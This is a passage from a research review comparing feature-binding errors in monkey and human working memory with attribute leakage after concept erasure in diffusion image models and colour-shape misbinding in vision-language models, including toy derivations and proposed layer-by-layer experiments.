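Alleman and colleagues then estimated how often the activity on swap trials came from an error pattern rather than the correct one. They weighted each trial by the probability that its answer was a swap, so they did not have to sort ambiguous answers into categories.

The estimated share for misbinding in storage was 30% to 58% in monkey E and 44% to 64% in monkey W. These estimates are very uncertain, and the share was clearly above 25% in only three of E's 13 sessions and two of W's ten. In a separate analysis of trials left out of the fitting, W showed some misbinding just before the cue appeared, and E showed none.

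The evidence was much stronger after the cue. Error patterns accounted for 67% to 79% of E's swap trials and 74% to 88% of W's, and nearly every session showed the effect. Selecting the wrong item explained the activity better than misreading the cue did in E, and about equally well in W. The post-cue estimate combines two error patterns, so it has more chances to fit, but the analysis of left-out trials also found the selection error in both monkeys within half a second of the cue.

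When the cue came before the squares, the monkeys made a similar mistake with the cue. Before the squares appeared, a decoder trained on correct trials could read the cue from monkey E's activity as well on swap trials as on correct ones. For monkey W, it did only slightly worse on swap trials. Once the squares were on the screen, the decoder's accuracy was 20 to 38 percentage points lower on swap trials than on correct trials. The monkeys had evidently remembered the cue but made a mistake when using it.

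The activity after the cue cannot by itself show that the monkeys selected the wrong item. If a monkey had mistakenly stored blue above green and then correctly selected the upper item, blue would be the target and the cue would still indicate the upper square. Selecting the wrong item would produce the same pattern. The case for selection errors therefore depends on the monkeys having stored the colours in the right places during the first delay, where the evidence is weakest. Both monkeys showed clearly more evidence of error in the second delay than in the first, which helps the case, and the other version of the task also supports it.

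Guessing is a less likely explanation. The activity gave no sign that the monkeys had forgotten one of the squares. Monkey E answered as quickly on swap trials as on correct ones, and monkey W was at most 20 milliseconds slower.

### How people find an item in memory

Experiments on people suggest one reason why selection fails. Schneegans and Bays (2017), in *Neural Architecture for Feature Binding in Visual Working Memory*, asked eight people to memorize six coloured discs. A second later, people saw one disc's colour and reported its location, or saw its location and reported its colour. Schneegans and Bays fitted a model in which memory contains a noisy colour and a noisy location for every disc, and people choose the disc whose remembered feature is closest to the cue. In the fitted model, people choose the wrong disc on 16% of trials when location is the cue and 51% when colour is,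 because they remember locations more precisely than colours.

A second experiment tested how people link two features when neither is a location. People memorized six coloured, tilted bars, then saw one bar's tilt and reported its colour and location. When they chose another bar's location, they also tended to report that bar's colour, and their answers showed no trace of the correct colour. The sizes of the colour and location errors correlated at about 0.3. A model that linked colour and tilt only through their shared location predicted a correlation close to this, while a model that linked them directly predicted almost zero.

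Some earlier experiments had found that moving the items disrupted memory less after several seconds, so location might matter only briefly. To test this, Brown, Kasem and colleagues (2021) compared delays of one and four seconds in *Mechanisms of feature binding in visual working memory*. With tilt as the cue, the correlation between errors was 0.32 after the short delay and 0.24 after the long one, not a significant difference. With location as the cue, people could look up colour and tilt separately, and the correlation was only 0.12 at both delays. The location model fit best for at least 10 of the 12 people in every condition.

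This suggests one reason size and colour might leak together from "a large red bench and a bird". If the model treats the bird's location as the bench's, the bird should become both large and red.

### Guesses, noisy cues or true misbinding

Researchers disagree about what causes swap errors in people. McMaster, Tomić and colleagues (2022), in *Swap errors in visual working memory are fully explained by cue-feature variability*, argue that the stored pairings are intact and that people pick the wrong item because they remember the cue feature imprecisely. They asked people to memorize ellipses of varying roundness, because the tilt of a rounder ellipse is harder to remember. People who had to find an ellipse by its tilt made more swaps when the ellipses were rounder. The researchers predicted the swap rate from the errors people made when reporting tilt, without fitting any parameters to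 the swaps. The prediction worked better than it should have if people were guessing whenever they had forgotten an item.

This explanation fits the monkeys less easily, because their two squares were about seven degrees of visual angle apart and a monkey would rarely have confused their locations. *Evaluating and excluding swap errors in analogue tests of working memory* (Bays, 2016) did find, though, that when people cued by location report the wrong item, it is mostly one of the nearest. Alleman and colleagues suggest that selection errors may occur at any distance, and that storage errors add to them when items are close together.

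Pagnotta, Santo-Angles and colleagues (2026), in *Alpha phase coding supports feature binding during working memory maintenance*, argue that true misbinding occurs. They tested the theory that the brain links a colour to a location when the neurons for both fire at the same point in a repeating rhythm. Twenty-six people memorized three coloured circles and, after two seconds, reported the location of each one. In magnetic recordings of their brain activity, the phase of rhythms at about ten cycles per second was less consistent before swaps than before accurate answers. The difference appeared while people held the circles in memory, before they knew which one to report first.

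Pagnotta and colleagues regard the unstable phase as a hallmark of swaps, but their comparison with other errors doesn't fully support this. On trials with inaccurate answers but no swap, stability was between that of accurate trials and that of swaps, and did not differ significantly from either. Unstable phase could therefore accompany poor memory in general.

Their review of the dispute allows for several causes. It cites a brain-imaging study in which activity before a swap reflected the location people were about to report rather than the correct one, which makes a last-moment guess unlikely. It also distinguishes between errors made when people take in the items, when they hold them in memory and when they retrieve them. It suggests that misbinding in the monkeys' first delay may have been hard to detect because the activity that represents a memory comes and goes.

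Even the word "swap" may be misleading. In *Evidence from multifeature whole-report in visual short-term memory*, Tabi, Husain and Manohar (2026) had people reproduce the colour and location of all three dots they had seen. Nearly half of the apparent swaps went only one way. For example, people gave one dot a second dot's colour but didn't give the second dot the first one's. If someone reported red correctly and then used it again for the blue dot, the analysis counted the second red as a guess. Yet that error is the closest match to most leakage in unedited image models, where the wood appears on the bird and the bench stays wooden.

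### Storage and selection in an image model

The text encoding is the image model's nearest equivalent to a set of stored items, and cross-attention selects from it. Unlike a monkey's memory, which varies from trial to trial, the text encoding of a given prompt is always the same. So if an edited model draws a wooden bird from one random seed and an ordinary bird from another, the text encoding can't explain the difference, though it may affect how often the error occurs.

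Where a method edits the model also limits where its leakage can begin. UCE does not change the text encoder, so the 17-point rise in leakage that Saha and colleagues measured after UCE must come from the altered keys and values or from later steps. Any trace of wood in the embedding of "bird" was there before the edit. Semantic Surgery alters the embeddings, so its leakage could begin there or in later steps.

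Studies of unedited models disagree about which stage causes binding errors. *ORCA* attributes them to a mismatch between the text encoding and the image side. *CCG Diffusion* (2026) compares several ways of improving attribute binding in Stable Diffusion and Sana, whose text encoder is a large language model. Guiding the attention tended to help Stable Diffusion more, while adding placement instructions to the prompt tended to help Sana more. According to the paper, this is because Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder represents attribute-object pairs poorly. *TIE* finds that hiding an attribute word inside CLIP has much less effect at later layers than at the first, so any linking CLIP does seems to happen early.

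*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* gives an example of wrong selection. When the picture contained a carrot and an eggplant and the prompt was "a purple carrot", the attention for "carrot" moved to the eggplant, which matched the colour cue better. In Schneegans and Bays' model, people make a similar error when noise in memory makes another item seem to match the cue better than the target does.

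### Testing an edited model layer by layer

Finding the stage at which an edited model fails requires measurements inside it. Wu and Summa (2026) have come closest to this in *Where to Look Is Not How to Fix*, though they studied unedited models. They compared 216 pairs of prompts that differed only in how usual the attribute was, such as a red pizza and a blue one. A score based on the text encoding alone separated the usual prompts from the unusual ones perfectly. It also predicted which unusual prompts would fail, though less accurately.

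Wu and Summa measured how much of the attribute's attention fell on the object inside the denoising network. The average gap in favour of usual prompts over unusual ones was largest in the deep layers of the network's first half. Strengthening the attribute's attention there had no detectable effect on the object's colour. Strengthening it in the second half increased the share of the object's pixels with the requested colour by less than one percentage point, and the gain was not significant after correction for the number of places tested. Changing the text embeddings to make unusual prompts more regular lowered the colour score by about seven points on six prompts.

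A place where an error is easy to detect may therefore be the wrong place to fix it. However, Wu and Summa's prompts each had one main object, so they tested whether the model applied an attribute at all, not whether it applied it to the right object.

A test of leakage needs prompts with the same words but different pairings, such as "a wooden bench and a bird" and "a bench and a wooden bird". Researchers could train a simple decoder on the unedited model's activity to distinguish the two pairings, using only images in which the correct object alone was wooden. They would then apply the decoder to images with misplaced wood, much as Alleman and colleagues trained on correct trials and tested on swaps. They would repeat this for the text embeddings, the output of each cross-attention layer at the bench's and the bird's locations, and the layers in between.

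The early denoising steps are the most important to examine. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) reports that early attention maps are already diffuse and fragmented when the finished image will have mismatched attributes.

The text embeddings preserve word order, so a decoder that reads all of them could work out the pairing from that order, even if the image side couldn't use it. The decoder should therefore read one embedding at a time, such as the one for "bird", and be tested on objects and materials that were not in its training set. I(O; Z | F) could then measure how much information each layer carries about the pairing beyond the list of features.

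After the edit, the same measurements would separate several possible failures:

| Result in the edited model | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| The text embeddings link "wooden" to the bird | Failure in storage |
| The embeddings are correct, but cross-attention delivers "wooden" to the bird's location | Failure at selection |
| "Wooden" goes to the bench's place, and a bird appears there | The bird has taken the bench's place |
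| Wood reaches the bird only in layers that connect image locations | Wood has spread within the image |

If the edited model also swaps the colours of a red cup and a blue plate, the same procedure would show at which stage binding is damaged.

A decoder trained on the original model might fail on the edited one only because the edit changed how the model's activity encodes the pairing. Researchers should therefore train a second decoder on the edited model. If the second succeeds where the first fails, the edited model still encodes the pairing in a different form, although its later layers may no longer be able to use it.

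Decoding also can't show that the model relies on the information at a particular layer. To test this, researchers could copy activity from the unedited model into the edited model one layer at a time, and only at the bird's location so that they don't bring back the bench. The copied activity should come from an image made with the same seed and prompt, in which the bird was ordinary. If copying the cross-attention output during the first few steps turned the wooden bird into an ordinary one, a selection failure would be the best explanation.

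## Monkey value codes and the trade-off between binding and generalization

A decoder can show where a model encodes which attribute belongs to which object, but what an edit leaves behind may depend on the form of that code. Alleman and colleagues assumed in their model of memory that the brain encodes a colour differently depending on which square has it. Johnston, Fine and colleagues measured how much such codes differ and calculated how this affects errors in *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* (2023). *Nature Neuroscience* published the final version in September 2024.

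### Two gambles on two sides of a screen

Six macaques chose between gambles for juice. Each gamble appeared for 0.4 seconds as a coloured bar that showed how much juice the monkey could win and how likely it was to win. The second gamble appeared one second after the first, on the other side of the screen. Both then reappeared, and the monkey chose one by looking at it. The monkeys picked the better gamble about 82% of the time. They had to keep track of which value belonged to which side, so they had to bind a value to a side, as perception binds a feature to an object.

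Johnston and colleagues analysed 929 neurons from five brain areas that respond to reward: the orbitofrontal, ventromedial prefrontal, pregenual cingulate and posterior cingulate cortex, and the ventral striatum. For each neuron they fitted the equation

firing rate = β₀ + β₁·value + β₂·side + β₃·value·side + noise

where side is 1 for left and −1 for right. The neuron's response to value is therefore β₁ + β₃ on the left and β₁ − β₃ on the right. Collecting these numbers for all the neurons in an area gives two vectors, v_left and v_right. Each is the direction in which the area's activity moves when the offer on that side gets better.

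The subspace correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the two vectors. It is 1 if the area encodes value in the same direction for both sides, and 0 if the directions are perpendicular. Noise alone would bring it below 1, so Johnston and colleagues also estimated each side's vector twice from resampled trials and correlated the two estimates to find the highest correlation they could expect.

The correlation was clearly below this ceiling in all five areas and clearly above zero in all but the posterior cingulate, so most areas encoded left and right values in partly aligned directions. In each area, between 10% and 19% of neurons responded to value and side in a way that only the model with β₃ could capture.

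### Why a factorized code can't hold two offers

Suppose the neurons encode side and value separately and add up their responses to the two offers. With a high value on the left and a low one on the right, the total is

r = f(left) + f(high) + f(right) + f(low)

Exchanging the two values gives the same four terms, so no decoder could tell the two situations apart. This remains true however complicated each f is. The code needs an extra term, g, that depends on the combination of side and value. The difference between the correct pairing and the exchanged one is then

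Δ = g(left, high) + g(right, low) − g(left, low) − g(right, high)

A decoder can recover the pairing if Δ is large compared with the noise.

The directions v_left and v_right lead to the same conclusion. If they are identical, the activity shows only the sum of the two values. If they differ at all, the activity along two axes gives two equations for the two unknown values:

r₁ = x_left + ρ·x_right

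r₂ = √(1 − ρ²)·x_right

Without noise, a decoder can solve these exactly for any ρ between −1 and 1. With noise of variance σ² on each axis, the total variance of the two estimates is 2σ² / (1 − ρ²). This total is 2σ² when the directions are perpendicular, 2.7σ² at a correlation of 0.5, and 10.5σ² at 0.9.

### What alignment is good for

Most areas had partly aligned codes, even though perpendicular codes bind best. Johnston and colleagues attribute this to generalization. If value has a similar direction on both sides, a monkey that learns what a bar is worth on the left can use that knowledge on the right.

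Their theory reduces value to high or low, which leaves four combinations of value and side. In a purely factorized code, these form a rectangle in the space of neural activity. The linear distance d_L is the length of the side that represents value. Patterns specific to each combination then push the four corners off the rectangle in different directions, and the nonlinear distance d_N measures how far apart these patterns are. Subspace correlation follows from the two distances:

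ρ = d_L² / (d_L² + d_N²)

So do the error rates. Φ(x) is again the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and σ is the noise. For two offers that differ in both side and value, the chance of confusing the correct pairing with the exchanged one is

P(misbinding) ≈ Φ(−d_N / (√2·σ))

A decoder that learns to tell high from low values on one side, and then has to do so on the other, makes errors at a rate of

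P(generalization error) ≈ Φ(−d_L² / (2σ·√(d_L² + d_N²)))

if the decoder has enough trials to estimate the average patterns accurately. Increasing d_N lowers the first rate and raises the second. The table applies these formulas to a hypothetical code in which the combined distance, √(d_L² + d_N²), is always 4σ.

| Subspace correlation | Misbinding | Generalization error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.2% | 50% |
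| 0.25 | 0.7% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 16% |
| 0.75 | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 50% | 2.3% |

A code in the middle has fairly low rates of both binding and generalization errors. Misbinding depends only on d_N and the noise, so even a highly aligned code can bind well if its distances are large enough. The range of codes that both bind and generalize well shrinks as the number of features, or of values per feature, increases.

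### Evidence from the neurons and from bad choices

Johnston and colleagues found a significant linear distance in all five areas and a significant nonlinear distance in all but the ventral striatum. They also trained a decoder on left offers and tested it on right ones, and its error rate was nearly identical to the rate the theory predicted. This match supports the generalization formula directly, but the misbinding formula only indirectly, because they had no comparable test for it.

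Most of these measurements concern one offer at a time, and the evidence is weaker for periods when the monkey had to keep both offers in mind. During those periods, activity in the posterior cingulate and the ventral striatum differed between trials that a spatial binding error would confuse, but the other three areas showed no significant difference.

To connect the code with behaviour, Johnston and colleagues trained a decoder to identify from neural activity whether the left or right offer was better. They trained it only on trials where the monkey chose the better offer, then tested it on other trials. The decoder's evidence for the correct side was weaker before bad choices in the orbitofrontal cortex (p = 0.04) and the posterior cingulate (p < 0.001), but not significantly weaker in the pregenual cingulate (p = 0.36). A decoder for whether the first or second offer was better showed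 no significant drop in any of the three regions. They conclude that before bad choices the activity shifts towards the wrong pairing of value and side.

This result has another possible explanation. On the training trials, the monkey always chose the better side, so the decoder could have learned to detect the coming choice. Its evidence for the better side would then fall before a bad choice even if the neurons had bound both values correctly. The analysis also used only 12 recording sessions, two of them from the posterior cingulate.

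Two other findings are consistent with the theory. When both offers were high or both were low, the neurons poorly distinguished which offer was on which side. The monkeys also made more bad choices on these trials, even when the difference in expected value was the same as on other trials. *Subspace orthogonalization as a mechanism for binding values to space*, an earlier version of the study, reports that the monkeys tended to choose more accurately in sessions where the directions were closer to perpendicular. Both findings are correlations, and nobody changed the alignment to see whether binding errors followed.

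### The curse of generalization

The trade-off may apply well beyond monkeys and gambles. In *No Coincidence, George*, Frankland, Webb and colleagues use it to explain why people can hold only about seven digits in mind, a limit made famous by the psychologist George Miller in 1956. A code that generalizes well represents similar things with similar patterns and new things with combinations of shared parts. Both properties make items easier to confuse when several are active at once, a problem Frankland and colleagues call "the curse of generalization".

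In one example task, people remember the colours of several squares. A factorized code can represent any display, but similar colours such as red and orange interfere with each other. People's performance falls sharply beyond four or five squares. With practice, people can form dedicated codes for familiar combinations, but this takes time and doesn't help with new ones.

*Bound by Semanticity* (Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues, 2026) turns part of this theory into formulas. In its simplest model, a system treats two items as similar if they lie within a fixed distance of each other, but it can't compare items farther apart. Let b be the share of all items within this distance of any given item. The system sees two items and then a third, the probe.

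In the identification task, the probe is a copy of one of the two items. The system gets it right unless the other item is also similar to the probe, in which case it has to guess:

p(identify) = 1 − b/2

In the generalization task, the probe is new, and the system must say which item is closer to it. It succeeds if exactly one item is similar to the probe, and otherwise guesses:

p(generalize) = 1/2 + b − b²

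When b is close to zero, the system identifies items perfectly but generalizes no better than chance. It generalizes best when b is one half, where accuracy is 75% on both tasks. With n items, identification accuracy becomes (1 − (1 − b)ⁿ) / (nb), so at b = ½ it falls to 47% for four items and 25% for eight.

Nurisso and colleagues found a similar trade-off in an image classifier trained on photographs of birds. The more weight the training gave to judging which species were closely related, the worse the classifier became at identifying species.

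Their formulas don't cover codes that build an item out of simpler parts, a limitation they acknowledge in the 2025 preprint. The formulas therefore apply better to whole concepts that resemble each other, such as horse and donkey, than to the parts of "blue couch". For erasure, they are more relevant to overlap between concepts than to attributes that remain after their objects are erased. Johnston and colleagues' theory applies more directly to attributes, because it separates what a combination of attributes shares with other combinations from what is unique to it.

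### Subtracting a couch

None of these papers applies the theory to concept erasure. The derivation here does, but it uses an invented example and treats an edit as subtracting a pattern, which is much simpler than what real edits do.

Take the prompt "a blue couch and a red chair". A factorized code represents it as

f(blue) + f(couch) + f(red) + f(chair)

Subtracting f(couch) leaves f(blue) + f(red) + f(chair). Blue no longer has an object, and nothing in the code shows which colour belongs to the chair, the only object left, so this code predicts leakage.

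A conjunctive code represents the same prompt as

g(blue couch) + g(red chair)

Subtracting g(blue couch) leaves only g(red chair), so no blue is left to leak. But a red couch has its own pattern, g(red couch), which the edit doesn't change. This code predicts incomplete erasure, because the engineer would have to remove every kind of couch separately.

Both outcomes occur in the edited models that Saha and colleagues tested. When they erased "couch" and requested a blue couch, the blue appeared on a potted plant. When they erased "bird", the models still drew "a red bird". A purely conjunctive code also can't explain why models that had lost "blue couch" could no longer draw a blue chair. If a single code produced all three results, it must be mixed.

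In a mixed code, "blue couch" contributes f(blue) + f(couch) + h(blue couch), where h is a pattern for the combination. Now take "a blue couch and a chair", in which the chair has no colour of its own, like the preserved objects in SEE's prompts. Suppose that all the patterns are perpendicular, that each f has length F and each h has length H, and that a plain chair also has its own h. Subtracting f(couch) leaves

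f(blue) + h(blue couch) + f(chair) + h(plain chair)

If the model draws the picture whose code is closest to this, it has three main candidates:

| Picture | Squared distance from the edited code |
| --- | --- |
| Blue couch and ordinary chair | F² |
| Blue chair, no couch | 3H² |
| Ordinary chair, no couch | F² + H² |

The engineer wants the ordinary chair, but it is never the closest. If F² is less than 3H², the couch survives (incomplete erasure), and if it is greater, the chair turns blue (leakage). In this code ρ equals F² / (F² + H²), so the switch happens at a subspace correlation of 0.75. The exact threshold depends on the assumptions, but higher alignment favours leakage over incomplete erasure regardless.

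The chair turns blue here without any binding damage, because the edit changes neither the remaining patterns nor the rule for choosing a picture. Giving the chair its own colour also helps keep it from turning blue. With "a blue couch and a red chair", the same subtraction leaves the code closer to a red chair than to a blue one whenever H is above zero, because h(red chair) remains in the code.

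Subtracting everything that "blue couch" contributes would leave exactly the code for an ordinary chair. But a permanent edit would also remove f(blue) from every other prompt, which could be why the models that lost "blue couch" also lost the blue chair. An inference-time method could subtract the full contribution for one prompt and leave "blue" intact in the next.

The example does not reproduce one of Saha and colleagues' results. After edits meant to remove "couch", the models still drew the couch for "a large couch and a donut" but also applied "large" to the donut. In the mixed code, the corresponding picture, a blue couch with a blue chair, is at a squared distance of 2F² + 2H², so it is never the closest.

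### Other explanations for the two outcomes

Leakage and incomplete erasure could also have separate causes. CLIP processes text from left to right, as *TIE* notes. An edit to "couch" can therefore leave the "blue" before it unchanged, regardless of which code the rest of the model uses.

The bird in "a red bird" could survive erasure because the edit was too narrow. Engineers usually erase the bare word "bird", and its embedding is different after "red". If CLIP simply added some red to the embedding, an exact linear edit would still remove the bird, as in the toy weight edit. The bird's survival therefore suggests either that the embedding changes less additively, which would be a kind of conjunctive coding, or that the edit was weak and worked only near its exact target. Either could explain Saha and colleagues' finding that erased objects survived more often when the prompt differed from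 the target by more attributes.

The two outcomes might also arise in different parts of the model. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) compares diffusion models with different prompt encoders. One encoder was trained together with the diffusion model, while the other was trained beforehand to keep concepts such as "red" and "apple" separate, then frozen. Separating the concepts only marginally improved accuracy on new combinations, and the paper concludes that the diffusion model itself has trouble binding concepts. The text embeddings could be largely factorized while the denoising network used a more conjunctive code, or the reverse.

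### Measuring alignment before an edit

The mixed-code account makes a prediction that researchers could test by measuring alignment in the unedited model. For a couch and a chair, they would calculate

v_couch = z(blue couch) − z(red couch)

v_chair = z(blue chair) − z(red chair)

where z is the model's average activity for a description at one layer, over many random seeds. The subspace correlation is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. As in the monkey study, it needs a noise ceiling, which researchers could estimate by comparing v_couch from half the seeds with v_couch from the other half. Text embeddings don't vary with the seed, so there they would vary the wording around the description instead.

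Subspace correlation measures whether "wooden" has the same effect on a bench as on a bird, while the ratio in the toy weight edit measures how much of "wooden" an edit to "bench" removes. An attribute with a low ratio could have a high or low correlation.

Researchers would then erase each object with a single method and record how often the object survives and how often its attribute leaks. If the account is right, combinations with higher alignment should show more attribute leakage and less object survival. Finding that both rates rose together, or that neither followed alignment, would count against the account. The comparison should control for how common each combination is, since a familiar pairing such as a red stop sign may have both an unusual code and an unusual error rate.

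Much of the method already exists for the text encoder. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) decomposes the embeddings of synthetic captions, including 10,000 that describe two objects with an attribute each, in nearly the same form as SEE's prompts. However, the part that such a decomposition leaves unexplained needs careful interpretation. *The Illusion of Control* (2026) fitted an additive model to the codes that three language models use for combinations of text attributes, such as a negative review of a Mexican restaurant. It explained 32% of the variance in the smallest language model and 48% in the largest. The paper attributes the rest to the way the encoder represents text, not to real interactions between the attributes. A large non-additive part therefore doesn't prove that a model has useful patterns for combinations. Researchers should first show that a decoder can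 use this part to identify which attribute belongs to which object.

Even a clear correlation between alignment and leakage could have a hidden common cause, so the best test would change the alignment directly. Researchers could do this by comparing the two kinds of model in *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*. They could check that the fixed encoder produces more aligned codes, then erase the same object from both models with the same method. The mixed-code account predicts more leakage, and fewer surviving objects, in the model with the fixed encoder. If the two models leaked equally, the alignment of the text embeddings would matter little, and researchers could next measure alignment in the denoising network.

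## Vision-language models that misassign colours and shapes

The mixed-code account depends on an assumption about how an image model encodes a blue couch, and nobody has checked that assumption in an edited model. Researchers know more about the codes inside vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words. These models also assign colours to the wrong shapes. Since 2025, researchers have altered the models' codes to see which changes make a model assign a colour to a different shape.

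### Errors that increase with shared features

In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, to list the objects in pictures of 8 to 15 coloured shapes. They counted the feature triplets in each picture, which are sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that misassigns a feature may report a yellow X. The models made more errors on pictures with more triplets, and on pictures with more objects.

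The same models never failed to detect a green circle among red circles, even with 50 of them. When they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as the number grew. People's search times show a similar contrast. Splitting a crowded picture into separate images raised GPT-4v's accuracy at naming every feature from 85% to 100%.

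Campbell and colleagues go slightly too far when they infer that the models use factorized codes, which they call compositional. They reason that objects would not interfere with each other in a conjunctive code, but in Johnston and colleagues' theory, a code can contain patterns for combinations and still misbind if those patterns are weak compared with the noise. The errors therefore suggest that the conjunctive part of the code is too weak for crowded pictures, not that it is missing.

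The study also had DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion Ultra and two Google models generate pictures of similar scenes, and human raters found more errors when the prompts contained more triplets. This suggests a stricter test for binding damage after an edit. The prompt "a red cup, a red plate and a blue plate" contains a triplet, unlike "a red cup and a blue plate". If erasing "bench" weakens binding in general, blue cups should become more common in images from the first prompt before colours start to swap in images from the second.

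### How often current models do this

Newer models make these errors less often. In *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 524 images, mostly photographs, that each show three to six objects of one kind, such as a row of cars. They asked seven models 9,580 questions about the objects' colours and positions. Gemini-3.5-Flash gave an answer that belonged to another object in the image on 5.8% of questions, and Qwen3-VL-Plus did so on 9.3%. For five smaller open models, the rate ranged from 14% to 34%.

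About 80% of these wrong answers came from the object next to the correct one. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that neighbours compete, but most of the rows have only three objects, so an answer taken at random from the others would come from a neighbour about 60% of the time. Some questions also mention a neighbour's colour, as in "What color is the car to the right of the red car?", and a model might repeat it. The effect of distance is probably real but smaller than it appears from the 80% figure.

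*What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026) shows another way such tests can mislead. Six models answered 66% to 95% of questions about parts and wholes correctly when a plain grey image replaced the picture, because the wording gave the answer away. Their answers to colour questions depended much more on the picture. The same grey-image check would show how often the verifiers in Saha and colleagues' leakage test answer "yes" because of the question alone.

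Chodavarapu also tested whether models that fail at combining features tend to report objects that aren't in the image. Across 200 images, the correlation between the two errors was about −0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.09. An edited image model could likewise bind poorly without being any more likely to draw an erased object, so the two problems need separate measurements.

### Replacing one colour with another

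Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, looked for the internal representations behind these errors in three open models: Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3. Each model divides a picture into a grid of patches and converts them into vectors, called tokens, which its language model processes along with the question. To find a vector for a concept such as "red", they averaged tokens from many pictures that contained it, subtracted the average over all concepts, and scaled the result to length one.

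To replace concept A with concept B, they changed every token h to

h′ = h − (h·v_A)·v_A + (h·v_A)·v_B

The product h·v_A measures how much of A the token contains. The edit removes that much of A and adds the same amount of B. On photographs with a single main object, the three models then reported the new colour in 85%, 88% and 96% of attempts. Shapes were much harder to replace in photographs, with success rates of 20%, 1% and 26%.

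The formula applies to every token in the picture, so it can't by itself recolour one object and leave another unchanged. If a red cup stands beside a red plate, replacing red with blue should turn both blue.

A vector for a combination, such as "red square", seems to offer more control. Savietto and colleagues made vectors for 36 combinations of colour and shape and used them on pictures of several shapes. An edit counted as a success if the model reported the new object, no longer reported the old one, and answered as before about a third. Edits succeeded 78% of the time in Qwen, 36% in InternVL and 75% in Gemma.

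However, C never shared a colour or shape with A or B. An invented example shows why that matters. Let r, b, y, s, t and c be perpendicular vectors of length one for red, blue, yellow, square, triangle and circle. Suppose that the vector for "red square" is (r + s)/√2 and the vector for "blue triangle" is (b + t)/√2. Replacing the red square with a blue triangle has these effects:

| Object | Token before | Token after |
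| --- | --- | --- |
| Red square | r + s | b + t |
| Red circle | r + c | c + ½r − ½s + ½b + ½t |
| Yellow circle | y + c | y + c |

The red circle loses half of its red and gains some blue, although the edit wasn't meant to change it. The yellow circle (C) is unaffected. Savietto and colleagues' pictures also contained other shapes that shared a feature with A, but the questions were only about A, B and C. Asking about those other shapes would show how far the edit spreads.

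Applying the formula only to the square's tokens would protect the circle, but only if the researcher knows which tokens those are. HGSS similarly selected among the words of a prompt, and most of its improvement came from that step.

The result also depends on which direction is edited, and a direction that reveals whether a concept is present can evidently be a poor choice. Savietto and colleagues trained linear detectors that recognized colours with over 99% accuracy, but using the detectors' directions for the replacement worked in only 4% of attempts in Qwen and Gemma.

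### Overlapping codes and attention to the wrong object

The red circle changes in this example because the code for a combination is the sum of its parts. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested how close Qwen2.5-VL comes to such an additive code. They measured the similarity between its codes for 16 coloured letters and compared the results with two ideal patterns: a factorized one, in which letters that share a colour or shape are moderately similar, and a conjunctive one, in which every letter is equally different from all the others. The measured similarities correlated at 0.93 with the factorized pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive one.

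The second figure may not be evidence of a partly conjunctive code. If the ideal factorized pattern gives a similarity of 1 to identical letters, ½ to letters that share one feature and 0 to the rest, it correlates at 0.63 with the ideal conjunctive pattern, so a purely factorized code would produce the same figure. The factorized pattern explains about 86% of the variance, which still leaves room for a small conjunctive part.

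In Savietto and colleagues' search task, the models had to say whether a particular coloured shape was present among up to 40 others. Accuracy fell as the vector for the most similar of the other shapes became more like the target's, with correlations of −0.90 to −0.97 when the target was present and −0.69 to −0.88 when it was absent. These correlations are stronger than they would be for single trials because they use averages over groups of trials. Similarity between the vectors also depends mainly on whether two shapes share a feature, so the result partly repeats what Campbell and colleagues found by counting triplets.

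Haputhanthri and colleagues offer a possible mechanism. When shown pictures of 50 letters, Qwen2.5-VL directed more attention to letters that shared a feature with the target than to letters that shared none. An edited image model might make a similar error if the erased object's location still matches "wooden" poorly and another location matches it better.

### Looking at one object at a time

People avoid many binding errors by attending to objects one at a time. Haputhanthri and colleagues tested whether this also works for models by training two versions of Qwen2.5-VL. One answered directly, while the other first had to point to each object by writing down its coordinates, shape and colour.

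Both versions learned to find a single target almost perfectly. When the pictures contained several targets, which should make the task easier, only the pointing version remained accurate. The direct version had apparently learned a shortcut that depended on there being one target. In a counting task, both trained on pictures with at most ten objects. On pictures with 11 to 15, the direct version dropped to 0% accuracy while the pointing version still did well. But counting is weaker evidence about binding, because the direct version had never been trained to give an answer above ten, and the pointing version numbered the objects as it went.

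The coordinates themselves seem to matter, since replacing them with dots or putting them after each description made the training less effective. This fits the idea that a model binds features better if it selects a location before reading the features there.

Campbell and colleagues predicted that ordinary training on crowded pictures would reduce binding errors only by replacing factorized codes with more specialized, conjunctive ones, which would generalize less well. The failures of the direct version fit this prediction, but they don't show that its codes changed in this way. Chodavarapu also found limited generalization after training three families of models to prefer correct answers over close alternatives. Accuracy on spatial questions from another benchmark rose by 3, 23 and 6 percentage points, but there was little or no gain on most other tasks.

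A diffusion model updates every part of the picture at once, so it has no direct equivalent of pointing. Researchers could approximate it by encoding "a bird" and "a wooden bench" separately and letting each object's region attend only to its own phrase. If the edited model still produced wooden birds more often than it did for "a bird" alone, the attribute "wooden" must have spread between regions inside the denoising network.

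### An index that ties features together

The success of pointing suggests that location helps these models keep objects apart. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found how this works in Qwen2-VL. They gave the model a picture of several shapes and a caption that described all but one of them, then recorded the model's activity as it described the remaining one. The activity reflected that shape's position in the middle layers, and its colour and form a few layers later. The model appears to work out a position first and then use it as an index to look up the features there.

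Assouel and colleagues tested this by exchanging the indices of two objects. They averaged the difference D between the attention keys at two positions over many pictures, then changed the keys of the objects at those positions:

K_A′ = K_A + D and K_B′ = K_B − D

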